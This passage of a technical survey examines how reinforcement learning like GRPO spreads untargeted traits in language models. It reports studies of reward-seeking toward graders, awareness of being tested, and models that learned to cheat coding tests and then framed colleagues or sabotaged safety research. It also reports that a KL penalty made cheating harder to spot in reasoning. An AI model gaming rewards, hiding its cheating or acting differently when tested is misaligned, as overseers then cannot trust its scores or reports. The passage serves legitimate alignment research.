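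When the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, its behaviour changed too, which is evidence about its motives. The explanation by selection still rests mostly on argument. It requires that rollouts guided by the grader's preferences had higher advantages than other rollouts for the same task, and Højmark and colleagues' main results do not include that comparison. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning about equally often, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, so counting such mentions alone would have missed the change.

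If selection is responsible for reward-seeking, then the trait helps the model earn reward and is not incidental. Højmark and colleagues cite some support for this from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell. This suggests the representation helped the model score well, although changing a model's activations can also lower its score by disrupting other things.

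Training that rewards cheating seems to increase reward-seeking too. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks whose tests they could pass without solving the problem, and both learned to do so. The grader gap for one coding style, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

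### An attempt to reproduce the result

The o3 finding comes from a single run. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The shift towards the grader did not appear.

This is a reason not to assume that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. Olmo 3 may also have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or less varied tasks. Planting a known preference for the grader in Olmo 3 and checking that the method detects it would help distinguish these explanations.

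The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one of which had about three more weeks of RLVR but was otherwise the same. The version with more training remarked in its reasoning roughly twice as often that it was being tested. Such remarks were almost absent after pretraining, became common after fine-tuning on examples, and largely disappeared after training on preferred and rejected answers, before RLVR brought them back.

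A model can notice a test without trying to please the grader, so remarks about being tested are compatible with vigji's result. The remarks may even be a verbal habit that doesn't affect what the model does. Comparing the advantages of rollouts with and without them would show whether the reward favoured them, and deleting them from half-finished reasoning would show whether they affect the answer.

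### Wider misconduct after learning to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used DAPO, a method closely related to GRPO, to train two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems. The tests had loopholes, and passing them earned four times as much reward as using the right format.

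In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to use them in most settings. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers measured wider misconduct with six evaluations unrelated to the programming problems. The table covers the four runs in which a model learned to cheat after training on the documents. The last column follows from the other two.

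| Model and run | Average misconduct | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the misconduct in three of these runs comes from one evaluation, in which the model can blame a colleague. Blaming a colleague is a serious failing, but it doesn't suggest that learning to cheat made the models bad in general. GPT-OSS-120B's misconduct barely increased when it learned to cheat from the prompt, and it fell when the researchers combined the prompt with the documents.

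Golechha and colleagues also trained the models with the loopholes closed, for comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more if it had been able to cheat. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because its misconduct also rose somewhat without cheating. The documents alone had already increased misconduct in the larger Olmo model and in GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect.

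The reward directly favoured cheating, but it did not depend on framing a colleague. A programming problem offers no opportunity to frame anyone, so this behaviour could not vary among the rollouts of a group, and its covariance with advantage on the training tasks was zero. If cheating caused the framing, the effect must have come through parameters that the two behaviours share, as with the refusals that Barzdukas and colleagues planted in Gemma. One explanation is that cheating strengthens a general tendency to act badly, as if the model were playing a character that it then plays in other settings too. The experiments show that the misconduct can spread, but they do not establish this explanation.

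With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the larger Olmo model still learned to cheat, but it more often claimed in its chain of thought to be solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, it more often discussed the cheating openly, and it also misbehaved more in the other evaluations. The penalty acts on every token, while a cheat may need only a few, so it may have preserved the usual wording of the reasoning without preventing the change in behaviour. Developers who rely on the penalty to restrain a model's style could make cheating harder to detect.

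### Training for good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A language model used these to generate difficult conversations in 12 domains, such as medicine and law, each with its own criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

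The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5 per cent, and that model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

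A control run shows that the reward for good traits caused the improvements. The researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding good traits had significantly improved seven. Only what earned the reward changed, so the control serves much the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' shuffled advantages.

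Training therefore rewarded the good traits, whereas the lower rate of cheating in code was a side effect in the health-only run, since no health conversation rewarded it. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a model has broad traits that affect many behaviours at once. Their own data support this only weakly, because scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of about 0.1 across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5.

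The results also don't show what motivates the model. A reward-seeking model would do well on the same evaluations if it had learned that graders value honesty and caution. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations based on real user conversations, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, and the researchers accept that awareness of being tested may still play a part. It would be more informative to apply Højmark and colleagues' method to this model. If it stayed honest after learning that the grader rewards dishonesty, the training would have done more than teach it what graders like.

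The first problem in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* is whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align. The concern is greatest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later, because its good scores would then be weak evidence of what it will do.

The training also made the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. They do not explain all the gains, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. The extra refusals may be incidental, if cautious answers scored well and refusals became more common along with them, or the criteria may have rewarded some refusals directly.

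*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), a smaller replication, used GRPO to train GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. As in the original study, the model improved in domains outside the training data and on separate alignment tests. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien think this is because their synthetic data was not good enough for those models or because newer models have less room to improve. They have published their code, data and trained models, so other researchers could sample new groups of answers and check whether refusals receive higher advantages than other answers to the same prompt.

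## Ways to keep an unwanted trait from spreading

To keep a trait from spreading, developers can change the reward, change how GRPO normalises it, start from a model that rarely shows the trait, or limit what each training update can change. Most tests of these remedies concern the language a model reasons in, which a program can check with little computation.

### Adding, multiplying or requiring the right language

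DeepSeek added its language score to the other rewards, which lets a model trade language against correctness. If a correct answer adds $c$ to the reward and using the requested language adds $w$, reasoning in English instead increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $w/c$. DeepSeek gave both terms a weight of 1, so no gain in accuracy could make up for the language reward lost by reasoning entirely in English. With a smaller language weight, a smaller gain in accuracy would be enough.

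A multiplicative term scales the rest of the score instead of adding to it. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one in *CantoneseLLM v2* to train models to reason in Cantonese. Half of their score came from the task and half from the average of three auxiliary measures, such as the length of the reasoning. They multiplied the total by 1 for Cantonese, by 0.1 for standard written Chinese and by 0 for text mainly in Latin letters. If language had been a fourth auxiliary measure, it would have made up only an eighth of the score, and using another language would have raised the score whenever it improved accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. With the multiplier, a response in written Chinese needs ten times the initial score of a Cantonese response to match it.

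The strictest reward designs give no credit for a correct answer in the wrong language. LANG, a method introduced in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 for the wrong language or format, so even a wrong answer in the right language scores higher than a correct one in the wrong language.

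The table shows these rules applied to the eight answers to the algebra problem. The additive version gives 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for keeping to one language.

| Answer | Number | Advantage, correctness only | Additive | All-or-nothing | −1 for mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mixed languages | 2 | +1.29 | +1.20 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Correct, one language | 1 | +1.29 | +1.44 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
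| Wrong, mixed languages | 2 | −0.77 | −0.91 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, one language | 3 | −0.77 | −0.68 | −0.38 | +0.54 |

The small additive bonus barely changes the advantage of a correct answer that mixes languages. Both stricter rewards make that advantage negative, so training discourages these answers even though they are correct.

Each strict rule has a drawback. The −1 rule gives wrong single-language answers a positive advantage whenever mixed-language answers outnumber correct single-language ones, as they do here by four to one. The all-or-nothing rule makes the whole update here depend on one answer. If that answer had been wrong, all eight would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

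### A weak bonus against a strict penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on two models DeepSeek distilled from R1. They trained the models on mathematics questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested them on MMATH, a set of 374 problems in ten languages. A response counts as consistent only if a detector finds the question's language, and no other, in both the reasoning and the final answer. The table gives averages over the five training languages.

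| Reward | 1.5B consistent | 1.5B accuracy | 7B consistent | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Correctness only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Additive, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| −1 penalty, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| −1 penalty, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

In the runs with the penalty, correct answers also earned a bonus when another model judged that their reasoning matched the model's own English solution. The bonus improved accuracy but not consistency. Without it, the smaller model was still consistent in 99.2 per cent of answers after the first round, and its accuracy was 31.7 per cent.

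With weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on language, switching to English increases the reward when it raises accuracy by more than 11 points. We can roughly estimate the accuracy gap between English and each of the five other languages by comparing the larger model trained for correctness alone, which had stopped using all five, with the one trained under the penalty.

| Language | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, −1 penalty | Gap (points) | Consistent with additive reward |
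|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 66.8% | 64.5% | 2.3 | 99.1% |
| French | 65.7% | 60.6% | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| Thai | 65.8% | 54.7% | 11.1 | 90.2% |
| Japanese | 66.1% | 53.9% | 12.2 | 91.2% |
| Korean | 65.2% | 52.2% | 12.9 | 0.0% |

Korean had the widest gap and was the only language that this model stopped answering in under the additive reward. The close match with the 11-point threshold may be partly luck, because the gaps come from test scores after training and could have been different during training. The threshold also doesn't explain why the smaller model stopped answering in Portuguese, where its gap was under 7 points. The tendency to answer in English may have carried over from the other languages.

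### Why some studies found no loss of accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' method still loses some accuracy to keep models in the user's language. Compared with one round of training for correctness alone, the smaller model scores 7 points lower and the larger one 4 points lower. The researchers write that the method almost overcomes this trade-off, since the trained models solve more problems in the user's language than the original models solved in any language.

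Fan and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by giving the model hints. At first, each training question came with a full solution in the same language, written by DeepSeek-R1. They then shortened this hint step by step until it was gone, and removed it sooner for languages in which the model was already finding correct answers. In a pilot study, keeping the hints throughout training raised the training reward but lowered test scores, because the model had come to depend on them.

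On MMATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 28.9 per cent accuracy when GRPO rewarded correctness and format, 26.7 per cent when a language reward was added, and 29.4 per cent with LANG. The model trained only for correctness and format gave a correct answer in the right language on 3.3 per cent of problems, compared with 28.6 per cent for LANG. LANG's hints made up for the accuracy lost with the language reward, but they might also have helped the model trained only for correctness and format, which had none.

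In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages to reason in Japanese. The first stage added partial rewards for format, language and correctness. The second rewarded only correct answers in a precise format. The table lists these results alongside those for the Cantonese models and the Greek models from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

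| Study | How training set the language | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 7B | all-or-nothing reward, fading hints | nearly all correct answers | 29.4%, against 28.9% for GRPO without a language reward |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B | multiplier | nearly all, except in programming | 62.8%, against 69.5% before fine-tuning |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B | multiplier | all the examples published | 73.2%, against 74.4% before fine-tuning |
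| Jinnai, 8B | additive reward, then a stricter one | 100% | close to English reasoning on most English tests, lower on Japanese science and mathematics |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 35B | fine-tuning on examples | about 98% | 73.7%, against 80.6% before fine-tuning |

Differences of a few points may be due to chance. In the Greek study, repeating one fine-tuning run with a different random seed changed the score by up to 7.7 points, more than the apparent drop in score from reasoning in Greek. The Greek figures are therefore weak evidence of a drop, and LANG's half-point lead over ordinary GRPO is also weak evidence that there is none.

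Performance may also fall on tests that have little to do with reasoning. On Jubaku, a test of Japanese cultural bias, Jinnai's model scored 85.8 per cent, while the model it started from scored 97.9. Jinnai suspects that training mainly on mathematics and code weakened the model's social judgement. If so, the language of its reasoning did not cause the drop.

### Normalising each reward separately

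GRPO usually adds several rewards together before it compares the answers, so different combinations of rewards can receive the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards and totals 2, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

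Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for answer $i$, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch. Before that step, the answer that earns one reward has an advantage of +0.71, and the one that earns both has an advantage of +1.41.

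In the algebra example, if correctness and keeping to one language each add 1 to the reward, a correct mixed-language answer and a wrong answer in one language both total 1. GRPO therefore gives both an advantage of +0.21, while GDPO gives the first +0.29 and the second +0.23. GDPO separates the two but does not discourage correct mixed-language answers, so developers still have to decide how much weight to give language consistency.

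GDPO can't separate every tie. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly when weighted equally, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. If every correct answer in a group mixed languages and every wrong one did not, the model would learn no more from that group under GDPO than under GRPO.

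The experiments cover tool use, mathematics and programming rather than language. In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted tool calls from 76.3 per cent with GRPO to 80.7 per cent, and average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent. Removing the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, left accuracy at 29.3 per cent, but the model never learned the format.

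Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a second reward for answers under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of that reward hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the reward only to correct answers was a better way to prioritise correctness. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. To prioritise language instead, one would reward correctness only when the answer is in the right language, as the all-or-nothing reward does.

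Normalising each reward separately can turn a small difference into a large penalty when the reward is graded, like DeepSeek's share of words in the target language. If one answer in a group of eight contains a single foreign word, GRPO gives it the full −2.65 only when the other rewards are equal. GDPO's formula gives it that penalty for language whenever the other seven answers are entirely in the target language. A reward that ignores a few foreign words would avoid this.

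### Warm-up and filtered data

Supervised warm-up fine-tunes the model on examples of the wanted behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. One benefit is that it gives GRPO something to reinforce. Warm-up kept the share of Jinnai's batches with no variation in reward below 7 per cent, compared with an average of 58 per cent without it.

Warm-up may not be enough if the model has too little experience of the language. Jinnai's successful model had extra pretraining on Japanese and switched to Japanese reasoning within a few hundred GRPO steps. The ordinary Qwen-3-8B received the same warm-up and language reward, but after 15,000 steps it used Japanese in just 3.1 per cent of its reasoning, and only when the task asked for it.

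Warm-up can also keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading by making it rare, though it mainly delays the spread. If English answers started at 2 per cent of rollouts and were right 25 percentage points more often, they would make up half after about 70 updates at the earlier step size. Park and colleagues' Llama model wrote 98 per cent of its words in Ukrainian before training and still drifted into English. The fine-tuned Greek model kept reasoning in Greek on 98.2 per cent of items through later training for accuracy, possibly because its accuracy gap was smaller or because it had too little training for the gap to matter.

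Fine-tuning data can introduce new traits. Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from a quarter of the fine-tuning examples for their 8-billion-parameter model so that it could still answer without reasoning. After fine-tuning, the model skipped reasoning in 64.5 per cent of its outputs, and its average benchmark score fell by 20.5 points. They fine-tuned their larger model on short translated examples, and its reasoning shrank to about a tenth of its former length.

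They then trained both models on pairs of the models' own answers, in which the better answer was always longer than the worse one. This restored the reasoning but also made the models less likely to begin with a bare letter on multiple-choice tests that asked for a letter alone. The share of answers that did so fell from 99 per cent before fine-tuning to 70 per cent after it and 10 per cent after training on the pairs.

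Filtering a model's outputs before reusing them is therefore a form of selection too. The trait rate in the kept data differs from the original rate by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{kept}, s)}{\text{share kept}},$$

where "kept" is 1 for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. A filter against goblins lowers their rate directly, but a filter that prefers long or playful answers can raise the rate of whatever accompanies them. Comparing trait rates before and after filtering would reveal this at little cost. If OpenAI had only filtered its data, without also removing the reward that favoured goblins, it would have lowered their starting rate but left the pressure in place.

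### How much the KL penalty restrains

The KL penalty resists any departure from the reference model, so it needs no detector. A simple case shows how strong it has to be. Suppose the model chooses its language at a single token, the reference model chooses the unwanted one at rate $T_0$, and answers are equally long in both languages. If the unwanted language raises accuracy by $\Delta$, its rate $T$ stops rising when

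$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\, T(1-T) = \beta\,(T - T_0).$$

The left side is the push from GRPO's advantages and the right side is the pull of the penalty. With a starting rate of 10 per cent, an accuracy gap of 5 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate settles at 66 per cent for the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 99 per cent for the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. If there is no accuracy gap, the penalty pulls the rate back to 10 per cent whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty is therefore better at reversing changes that arise by chance than at suppressing traits that accompany correct answers.

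A KL penalty weight ($\beta$) of 0.04 did not stop Barzdukas and colleagues' Gemma model from moving to Chinese reasoning, and a weight of 0.01 did not stop one format from taking over in Zhao and colleagues' GRPO runs. Neither team designed its experiment to test how the penalty affects untargeted traits. That test would require training the same model at several values of $\beta$ and measuring an untargeted trait in each run.

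A stronger penalty also limits changes developers want, including better reasoning. Fan and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero and describe this as common practice.

### Putting a trait in removable weights

GRAFT, a method from October 2026, lets the model learn the trait but confines the updates from flagged rollouts to a separate set of weights, which developers later remove. A penalty instead trains the model to avoid the trait.

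For language mixing, a detector would flag the two correct mixed answers to the algebra problem, and training on them would update only the removable weights. Those answers also contain good algebra, so deleting the weights could remove some mathematical skill along with the mixing. Comparing the final model with one trained only on the unflagged answers would show whether the removable weights offer any benefit over dropping the flagged answers.

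The method depends on its detector, as a targeted penalty does. Penalising a detected trait can leave forms that the detector misses in place.

### Tracking traits during training

Developers already have the reward for every rollout, so they can measure how strongly GRPO favours a trait during training. They would calculate the covariance between the trait and the advantage within each group, then average it over many groups. This can help them detect a problem while the trait is still rare.

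R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each. Suppose that a trait appears in 1 per cent of answers and raises accuracy by 5 points on questions that the model solves half the time. The average covariance between the trait and the advantage is then about 0.001. Sampling noise is nearly five times as large in a single step, but less than half as large when averaged over 100 steps. If half the answers share the trait, the covariance equals the noise after one step.

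Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for checking a model's reasoning language directly. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' models scored well on multiple-choice tests while reasoning in the wrong language or script. In the Greek study, fine-tuning raised the share of reasoning in Greek from zero to about 98 per cent, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Measures of a trait also need checking, particularly for whether they depend on length. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* rejects any measure of behaviour whose correlation with the length of the reasoning is 0.6 or more in either direction, which removed three of the seven planned measures. On one of these, the fine-tuned model appeared to repeat itself 29 times less often, but only because its reasoning was shorter.

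Tracking also misses traits that nobody thought to measure. Jinnai set out to control the language of a model's reasoning and found that the model began 84.8 per cent of its reasoning traces by asking, in Japanese, whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The likely cause was the remedy's first-stage reward, which required at least ten tokens of reasoning. Jinnai suspects that the question was an easy way to reach that minimum.

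A broader search could compare how often successive versions of a model use each word and short phrase, then examine those whose use rose most. It would probably have caught both the request for permission and the goblins without anyone naming them in advance. It could still miss a change in motives, just as counting mentions of the grader would have missed one in o3.
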